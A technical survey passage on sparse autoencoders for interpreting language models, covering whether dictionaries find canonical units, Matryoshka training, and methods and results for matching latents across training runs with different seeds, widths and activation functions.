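In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

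Their first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent is novel, meaning it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the combined SAE is representing the same thing twice. Testing every combination would take too much compute, so Leask and colleagues counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

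By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with the SAE half its size, and adding them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and the smaller SAE has no similar latent. Most of this difference probably comes from width, because only about 6% of latents lacked a counterpart in a comparison of SAEs of the same size.

The larger SAE's other latents each resemble at least one latent in the smaller SAE. Replacing the smaller SAE's latents with these counterparts almost always lowered L0. Some of the counterparts resemble several of the smaller SAE's latents, which suggests that they combine concepts. For example, a small SAE might represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one fires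 on the blue square.

The second method trains an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on another SAE's decoder vectors to look for such combinations. A meta-SAE with 2,304 latents explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large GPT-2 dictionary, using about four latents per vector. It broke an "Albert Einstein" latent into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

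Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain latents that break down further, so making an SAE wider is unlikely to produce a single correct list of units. The network may still have basic units. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein. The parts it breaks into also depend on the meta-SAE's own width and sparsity, and the network might still use "Einstein" as one unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the width that works best for the task.

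### Matryoshka SAEs

The main response to these problems is to train several widths at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, ordered the latents and required the first few to reconstruct the input without the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

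Here x̂_m uses only the first m latents, and L_aux is the AuxK loss. The set M might contain 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. Suppose the "starts with L" latent is among the first 128 and the "lion" latent is not. If the "starts with L" latent doesn't fire on "lion", the reconstruction from the first 128 latents gets worse, because that reconstruction excludes the "lion" latent. This removes much of the benefit of absorption.

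Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption than in ordinary SAEs at an L0 of 40, and less overlap between decoder vectors. Performance on practical tests often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while the performance of other designs got worse. However, reconstruction was slightly worse and training took somewhat longer.

Hedging is another problem, because the first 128 latents are in effect a very narrow SAE. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues found that hedging adds a positive amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, while absorption adds a negative amount. They therefore gave the smaller reconstructions less weight so that the two errors would roughly cancel. This worked almost perfectly on synthetic data where the specific features were all equally common, but when their frequencies differed, no single weight suited all of them.

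On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked best on most tests. SAEs trained this way beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs at detecting concepts with few latents, at avoiding splits and on Targeted Probe Perturbation. Spurious Correlation Removal should measure the same thing as Targeted Probe Perturbation, but its scores were better at higher weights, and the team could not fully explain the discrepancy.

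Matryoshka training also requires choosing the nested sizes and their weights, and these choices affect which concepts become general latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

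## Matching latents between two training runs

Latents have no fixed order, so anyone comparing two dictionaries first has to work out which latents correspond. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Rescale every decoder vector to length 1, if training has not already done so.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every vector in one dictionary and every vector in the other. For two dictionaries of 16,384 latents, this gives about 268 million numbers.
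3. Pair the latents, either by giving each one its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary or by finding the best one-to-one pairing.
4. Choose a threshold, usually 0.7, above which a pair counts as a match.
5. Report the share of latents that pass, the average similarity of the pairs, or both.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

Suppose one run has latents a, b and c, another has p, q and r, and their cosine similarities are as follows:

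| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| b | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Nearest-neighbour matching from one run pairs latents a and b with p, and c with r. All three pairs pass the 0.7 threshold, and their average similarity is 0.88. Matching from the other run pairs p and q with a, and r with c. The average is then 0.78, and q's match falls below the threshold.

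One-to-one matching uses each latent once and maximizes the total similarity. The best pairing is a with q, b with p and c with r, for a total of 2.30. Pairing a with p would leave q for b and lower the total to 2.05. Latent a therefore fails the threshold, although its similarity to p is the highest in the table. This could happen if the first run had split a feature into a and b while the second kept it whole as p.

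Three latents have only six possible pairings, but the number grows as n!, so nobody can try them all for a real dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without doing so. It first turns each similarity into a cost, here 1 minus the cosine. Every pairing uses exactly one entry from each row, so subtracting a number from a whole row lowers the cost of all pairings equally and doesn't change which is best. The same goes for columns. Subtracting the smallest entry of each row, and then of each column, leaves

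| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| b | 0 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| c | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0 |

No entry is negative, so a pairing of all zeros must be the best. Latent b has a zero only at p, which leaves q for a and r for c. If no such pairing existed, the algorithm would keep subtracting until one did.

The running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took a few hours on a multi-core processor. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less computation, which is one reason Gerasimov and colleagues used it to compare 96 SAEs.

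In practice, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching has made little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that both rules matched 97.8% of the latents that at least one rule matched. Paulo and Belrose also found that the two rules matched almost the same share of latents. Where a latent's nearest neighbour was closer than its one-to-one partner, that neighbour was already paired with another latent, as in the example. Both studies compared dictionaries of equal size, and the rules could differ more if one dictionary had many near-duplicates that the other lacked.

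### Agreement scores

The mean maximum cosine averages the nearest-neighbour similarities:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\, \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

Here d_i and d′_j are decoder vectors from the two runs, each with m latents. Several latents in one run can match the same latent in the other, and the score depends on which run comes first. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) removes this dependence by averaging the scores from both orders, which would give 0.83 in the example.

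Song and colleagues proposed the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which uses the best one-to-one pairing π instead:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\lvert \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}) \big\rvert$$

It is 0.77 in the example. The absolute value treats opposite vectors as equal, but latents with opposite vectors have opposite effects because latent activations cannot be negative. If both runs contain a pair of opposite latents, like many of the dense latents described earlier, PW-MCC is the same whether the algorithm pairs them correctly or swaps them. Comparing the latents' meanings therefore requires keeping the sign.

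Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder rows. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. In their main comparison, the average similarity was 0.72 when the two matchings agreed and 0.33 when they did not.

The algorithm gives every latent a partner, however poor the match, so agreement between the encoder and decoder pairings is weak evidence unless the pair also passes the threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The pairings agreed for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also passed the threshold.

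Some of that agreement may come from the starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs from another SAE type, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs. Matching indices would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. One of these two pairs has an average similarity below 0.2, and its explanations describe one latent as firing on the word "average" and the other on mathematical formatting.

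All of these scores compare two runs at a time. To find out how reliably a particular latent recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues train N additional SAEs and estimate its reappearance probability:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of the } N \text{ runs with a latent at cosine similarity} \geq 0.7}{N}$$

A latent is called stable if the fraction of additional runs in which it has a counterpart is at least 0.95, and unstable if that fraction is at most 0.05. With N = 95 additional runs, a stable latent has a counterpart in at least 91 and an unstable one in at most 4. Such fine distinctions need many runs. With only two additional runs, a latent that recurs half the time has a one-in-four chance of appearing in both and looking perfectly stable.

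### What a cosine similarity of 0.7 means

A threshold of 0.7 can be too lenient. Two vectors with that cosine similarity are 46° apart, so the component of one along the other accounts for only about half of its squared length. In the compass example, north and northeast are 45° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so every latent in dictionary A has a match in dictionary B even though the two dictionaries have different basic directions.

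Written explanations offer a rough check on the threshold. Song and colleagues paired latents from two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and had a language model rate the similarity of their explanations from 1 to 10:

| Cosine similarity of the pair | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 8.3 |

Latent pairs below 0.58 mostly have different explanations, so a much lower threshold would count many false matches. The top group covers too wide a range to show whether 0.7 is a better threshold than 0.6 or 0.8, and each average comes from only 20 pairs.

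The exact threshold matters less when few pairs lie near it. Paulo and Belrose found two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a higher threshold lowered the share of stable latents for every type of SAE, but did not change which types were more stable. Reporting several thresholds is a simple precaution. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, gives the shares of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 along with the mean and median.

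### Agreement by chance

Even unrelated dictionaries agree to some extent, because each latent's match is the best of thousands of candidates. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The largest of F such values is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16. It is an approximation for large F and d, and the true average is about 0.14.

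Chance agreement rises when the activations fill fewer dimensions, because decoder vectors then mostly lie in the same small space. For 16,384 random directions:

| Dimensions filled | Formula | More exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 461 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The second row corresponds to an effective rank of 60%, which Wang and colleagues found for attention outputs. Random directions in 768 dimensions practically never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7, so a match at that threshold is not due to chance, though in 20 dimensions most random directions would have a match.

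A random-dictionary null estimates the matching score expected by chance. One draws random dictionaries of the same size, applies the same matching procedure and reports the result next to the measured score. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated the chance level of the mean maximum cosine from the theory of random unit vectors, and the result agreed with simulated baselines to within 0.03% in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

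Liu reports agreement as a multiple of the chance level. In a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, TopK SAEs reached a mean maximum cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times chance, so the chance level was about 0.30. On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, they reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. Chance there is only about 0.12 or less at the widths Liu tested, so the mean maximum cosine was below 0.6, lower than in the small transformer. Multiples of chance are therefore hard to compare between networks with different dimensions, and it is better to report the score and the chance level separately.

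Without a chance baseline for similarity, a pair of poorly trained dictionaries can look closer to convergence than it is. In 2026, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reported that in short runs on stored activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in when latents fired and how they affected the network lagged behind. In Liu's small transformer, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but decoder agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

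The 2026 study also treats pairwise comparisons between runs as dependent. Nine runs give 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so one unusual run affects eight scores. Treating the 36 scores as independent would make the error bars too small.

### Matching by firing pattern

Bal (2026) argues in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* that evaluations based on cosine similarity conflate the direction of a latent's decoder vector with the firing behaviour of its encoder. To test firing directly, one can run both SAEs on the same inputs and correlate the activations of each matched pair of latents.

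In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) matched latents between training runs for seven methods on the vision model CLIP. One of them, MP-SAE, chooses latents one at a time, each to fit the part of the input that the earlier ones left unexplained. Its matched decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for TopK, but the correlation between its matched activations was only 0.28, compared with 0.50. Someone who wanted reproducible detectors and compared only decoder vectors would therefore choose MP-SAE, even though TopK's activations were more consistent between runs.

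Choi and colleagues also paired latents by their firing patterns. They recorded each latent's average activation on each of 50,000 images and used these lists to match latents one-to-one. On two of their three agreement scores, the seven methods ranked the same as when the pairs came from decoder vectors. On the third, decoder similarity, the only change was that MP-SAE fell from just ahead of one other method to just behind it. Decoder matching therefore seems adequate for choosing pairs, even if it is not enough for judging how well they agree.

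Averaging a latent's activations over each image can hide differences in where it fires. Two latents could respond to different parts of the same photos and still have similar averages. For MP-SAE, the per-image averages of matched latents had a cosine similarity of 0.65, far above the 0.28 correlation between their individual activations. The cosine similarity of these averages also cannot be negative, because activations are never negative, so even unrelated latents usually score above zero.

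*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the deaths of hospital patients, combines the two kinds of evidence. For each latent, the paper shortlists candidates from the other run by decoder similarity, then picks the one that fires at the most similar times. Picking the best of several candidates raises the score even for unrelated latents, so the null baseline uses the same search on random shortlists of the same length.

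Firing patterns are especially useful for comparing SAEs from separately trained networks, because the same direction can mean different things in each network. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that the best cosine similarities between the decoders of such SAEs averaged about 0.9, but that the encoders did not transfer between networks.

### Matching by effect on the network

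Researchers who plan to edit a network need to know whether matched latents have the same effect on it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this by comparing the output change from removing a latent with the change from removing its match in the other SAE. On the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the share with high decoder similarity. It also suggests checking the difference between the two edits at the SAE's own layer before running the full output test.

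That difference can be large even for good matches. Removing a latent subtracts its activation times its decoder vector. If two latents both have activation f and their decoder vectors have cosine similarity c, the edits differ by a vector of length

$$f \sqrt{2(1 - c)}$$

When two edits of equal length have a cosine similarity of c = 0.7, the difference between them is 77% as long as either edit. At c = 0.9 it is 45%, and it falls to 10% only at c = 0.995. The two edits may still change the output in the same way if this difference doesn't affect later layers, so layer-level error is useful for screening but cannot replace the output test.

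### Duplicates, dead latents and rotated groups

Duplicate latents can inflate agreement. Suppose two dictionaries of ten latents each contain six copies of one common direction and four unrelated latents, whose best similarity to any latent in the other dictionary is 0.15. PW-MCC is 0.66, and 60% of latents pass the threshold. But the dictionaries share only one of their five distinct directions, and counting each direction once lowers the average to 0.32.

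Choi and colleagues found this effect in practice. One version of their method produced 5,564 duplicates among 12,288 latents on CLIP and had a decoder agreement of 0.85. Adding a penalty on similar latents left one duplicate but lowered the agreement to 0.78. When they removed duplicates before scoring, the first version's agreement fell, while the second version's stayed high.

Surplus latents can also make agreement between runs look too low, even when an SAE recovers the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 true features. The best one-to-one match between the true features and the latents had an average similarity of 0.95, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. The first average covers only the 80 matched latents, while PW-MCC covers all 160. If those 80 also had an average similarity of 0.95 between runs, the other 80 would average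 0.59.

A dead latent never fires, and if it also receives no gradient, it keeps its starting weights. Two such latents from runs with different seeds match only by chance, which lowers the average similarity between the runs. If the runs share a seed, the same dead latent has identical vectors in both and counts as a perfect match, although it learned nothing in either run.

Studies should state whether they include dead latents, because this changes the share that match. If 20% of latents are dead and 60% of the live ones have a match, the reported share could be 48% of all latents or 60% of live ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* excludes latents whose encoder row and decoder vector have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. This removes latents whose weights have collapsed, but it would miss a dead latent that still has its tied starting weights,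 since the similarity between those weights is 1.

Reviving dead latents can temporarily make two runs' latents more similar. Liu found that resampling them raised the mean maximum cosine similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training process rather than to learned structure. A likely cause is that both runs copied their new decoder vectors from similar, badly reconstructed inputs.

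Matching latents one by one can miss agreement between groups. For example, rotating 16 perpendicular latents within the 16-dimensional space they span can produce new vectors that each have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.25 or −0.25 with every old one. The two groups span the same space, but no latent passes the 0.7 threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar failure on synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Latents for those features had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, compared with nearly 1 for the rest, although the runs partly agreed on the space those latents spanned. Detecting such agreement requires comparing the spaces that groups of latents span instead of individual vectors.

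## How many latents return when the random seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents under the strict rule, which requires both encoder and decoder to match. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

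Training more SAEs yields counterparts for some of the remaining latents, but slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would lack a counterpart after eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share without a counterpart also seems to level off above zero as SAEs are added, since a power law with a constant term fitted it significantly better than one without.

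Gerasimov and colleagues estimated the probability that each latent reappears when the seed changes. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, on 1 billion tokens in a fixed order. The mean probability was about 0.75. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

Part of the gap between 42% and 75% may come from the matching rule, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule. The two language-model studies also used different models, layers and widths, so the rule's share of the gap is unknown.

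In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a decoder match in both other runs. With k = 64, 64% of latents were stable on Pythia-70M after 1 billion tokens and 57% on GPT-2 after 500 million. The GPT-2 figure agrees well with the 96-run study. If a latent reappears in another run with probability p, it has a match in both of two further runs with probability p². If p averages 0.75 across latents, p² must average between 0.56 and 0.75.

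Lim and colleagues found that stable latents on Pythia-70M resemble their matches in activations as well as geometry. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

### Sparsity level

All the studies that varied k in TopK SAEs on language models found less agreement between seeds at high values of k. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the unstable share rose from 5.3% to 11.8% and the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. Lim and colleagues tested higher values on Pythia-70M, and stability fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256.

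Dead latents explain only part of that collapse. At k = 256, 69% of latents were dead, but only about 16% of those that fired at least 100 times in the evaluation data were stable. Setting a separate matching threshold for each k, based on chance similarity, did not eliminate the collapse either. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with k = 256 can use 256 latents per token, half the number of dimensions, and sparsity does little to constrain which dictionary it learns.

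Runs can diverge when the limit on active latents is looser. In the four-point compass example, a second active latent let dictionary B reconstruct the data as accurately as dictionary A. The starting weights can then determine which dictionary a run learns.

Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence. Absorption gets worse as SAEs become sparser (lower k) and train for longer, but both changes improve agreement between seeds. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the usual test is not designed for MLP outputs.

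The k with the highest agreement may be the wrong one. On Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues tried six values of k from 20 to 640 and got the highest PW-MCC at 80. The decoder-overlap test described earlier suggested that SAEs on the same model mix features when L0 is below about 200. Correlations in the data determine much of this mixing, so separate runs can mix features in the same way.

### Width and depth

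Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents to their Pythia SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues got a less regular result when they compared three widths in nine combinations of model and layer. Five of the nine are shown here at the smallest and largest widths:

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
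|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine, while the unstable share rose in only five. So widening a dictionary usually lowers the proportion of latents that recur almost every time, but it doesn't reliably raise the proportion that never recur. One reason may be that a wider dictionary offers each latent more possible matches. The jump to 46.8% in Pythia seems to have a different cause, possibly many dead latents or too little training for so wide a dictionary.

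Agreement also depends on the layer. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the share of unstable latents generally fell with depth. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant agreement across the middle layers of Pythia and lower agreement in the early layers and the last layer.

### Training length

Longer training makes runs more alike, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main GPT-2 configuration on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off near 8%, or about 1,300 of the 16,384 latents. The stable share kept rising, but at a slowing rate. More training therefore makes latents that sometimes recur do so more often, but some latents remain specific to one run.

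Agreement between seeds can be much lower after a short run than after a longer one. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that rarely fired or that matched in only one of the two other runs. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion.

Undertraining may also explain an unusually low result for Pythia-70M. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the same layer that Lim and colleagues studied shared fewer than 2% of their latents under the strict rule, and fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match. The mean maximum cosine was at most 0.32, compared with a little under 0.2 by chance. These SAEs had twice as many latents as those of Lim and colleagues, but doubling the width has had a much smaller effect elsewhere.

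### Frequent and rare latents

Song and colleagues matched the latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often they fire:

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

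Frequent latents agree better on average, but the spread within most groups is larger than the difference between neighbouring groups. The figures of 0.51 and 0.96 come from the two extreme groups, which together contain only 160 of more than 16,000 pairs. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents fired more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18% for unstable ones.

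Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent relationship between how often a latent fires and whether it returns. The most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but many latents without a counterpart fired more often than some that always had one.

Lim and colleagues tested how well frequency predicts stability. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen stable latent ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one when latents are ranked by frequency, so guessing gives 0.5. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M and 0.49 on GPT-2. However, they left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. A cut-off like this would remove the two rarest groups in the table, where agreement is lowest. Frequency thus seems to help predict stability mostly for very rare latents.

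A better predictor of whether a latent would recur was how crowded its surroundings were, measured by its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. This scored 0.82 on Pythia-70M, and combining it with frequency and four other statistics from the same run raised the score to 0.87. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to include an isolated direction. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that many latents represent in every run.

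Crowding might also have made accidental matches more likely. To test this, they applied a random rotation to the other run's dictionary, which preserves its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted matches no better than chance. The activations of matched latents also agreed best in the most crowded regions.

### ReLU against TopK

Early studies found that ReLU SAEs trained from different seeds learned similar latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported this for SAEs trained on GPT-2, and Leask and colleagues found counterparts for about 94% of latents in SAEs of the same size.

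The loss also affected how many latents returned. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve the network's final output, different seeds gave quite different latents. Adding a penalty for errors in the activations of later layers made the latents similar across seeds again.

Paulo and Belrose then compared activation functions on GPT-2 and found more overlap for ReLU and gated SAEs than for TopK, even at the same sparsity. The most detailed comparison comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, also on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents throughout:

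| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU is more stable than TopK both at nearly equal L0 (62 against 64) and at nearly equal explained variance (0.856 against 0.862). When JumpReLU and TopK both explain 0.902 of the variance, 3.8% of JumpReLU's latents are unstable, compared with 11.8% of TopK's, though JumpReLU uses slightly more latents per token. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ranking of the types at every cosine threshold they tried.

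Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK may be less stable because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can swap one active latent for another. But JumpReLU is also discontinuous. Gerasimov and colleagues instead blame the hard limit on the number of active latents, since BatchTopK, which applies that limit across a batch, was almost exactly as unstable as TopK.

The four compass points illustrate how a sparsity penalty could help different seeds find the same latents. With k = 2, TopK's loss is the same for dictionaries A and B. A ReLU SAE's loss also penalises the sum of the activations, which is 1 per point for A and 1.41 for B, so its loss is lower for A.

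Song and colleagues, who measured agreement by PW-MCC, found the opposite ranking:

| SAE type | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. If two TopK SAEs perfectly reconstruct sufficiently varied data, and no two sparse combinations of latents give the same output, their dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of the vectors. The theorem guarantees this for a special set of k·C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of m latents. For 16,384 latents and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ examples, whereas each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples might be enough, but real SAEs also don't reconstruct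 perfectly. The researchers therefore treat their language-model results as evidence of approximate agreement and don't claim that the theorem guarantees it. They have no comparable theorem for ReLU, so the theory doesn't predict that ReLU should do worse.

### Why the studies disagree

Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each SAE type its highest PW-MCC. This raises all the scores, but every type gets the same advantage. ReLU might still have scored higher on Pythia with a wider range of settings, since its best score came at the strongest penalty they tried. TopK's best score on Pythia was also at the edge of the range, at k = 20. On Gemma, both types did best at intermediate settings, and TopK still led by 0.22.

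Choosing settings this way means that the SAEs being compared differ in sparsity and reconstruction. TopK SAEs are more stable when k is low, as Gerasimov and colleagues also found. But their ReLU SAEs were more stable than even TopK with k = 32, and ReLU stayed ahead when the SAEs were matched on either L0 or explained variance. Unequal sparsity could narrow ReLU's lead or widen TopK's, but it is unlikely to have reversed the ranking.

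Averaging similarities instead of counting matches above 0.7 is unlikely to explain the difference, because counting matches would almost certainly leave TopK ahead in these runs too. A ReLU average of 0.47 allows at most 68% of latents to reach 0.7, and only if every match scored exactly 0.7 and every other pair scored zero. For TopK, 83% of pairs scored above 0.58, and the average of those pairs works out to about 0.91, so most of them must have scored well above 0.7.

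Differences in what the seed changed are also unlikely to explain why the ranking of ReLU and TopK SAEs reversed. Paulo and Belrose kept the data order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues say their runs differed only in "training randomness", which could include data order. Even then, the ranking would reverse only if reordering the data disrupted ReLU SAEs far more than TopK SAEs, and there is no evidence that it does.

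Dead and rare latents are a better explanation. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and Song and colleagues report that their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead or very rare latents than TopK and gated ones. If the live ReLU latents agreed as well as the average TopK latent (0.82) and the dead ones matched only by chance (about 0.1), about half the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47. That is plausible for ReLU SAEs trained with a strong penalty. In two such SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2, 44% and 54% of latents did not fire over 500,000 tokens, although some were probably rare rather than dead.

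The ReLU SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues cannot have had many dead latents of this kind, because latents that match only by chance would count as unstable, and only 0.3% of latents were unstable. Their training used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies about ReLU, since only one of them measured dictionaries that were almost fully in use.

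Dead latents do not explain everything, because Gated SAEs had few dead latents in the experiments of Song and colleagues but still scored below TopK, whereas Paulo and Belrose found Gated SAEs more stable than TopK. The language model may also matter. Both studies that favour ReLU made the comparison on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, so a ranking on one model may not hold on another. A direct test would compute PW-MCC over live latents only and count matches in the same dictionaries, on all three models.

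The evidence so far suggests that ReLU latents recur across seeds more reliably than TopK latents if training keeps the ReLU latents alive, at least on GPT-2. This doesn't make ReLU the better choice in general, because its explained variance was 0.06 lower than TopK's at an L0 of about 60.

### Seed against training data

Changing the training text seems to alter a dictionary more than changing the seed does. In exploratory runs on GPT-2 small with 12,288 latents, about 55% of latents had a match when the seed changed. The share was 29% between SAEs trained on the Pile and RedPajama, two broad text collections, and 6% between RedPajama and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Switching from TopK to JumpReLU on a collection of web pages left 57% matched, about the same as changing the seed. These were small comparisons, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

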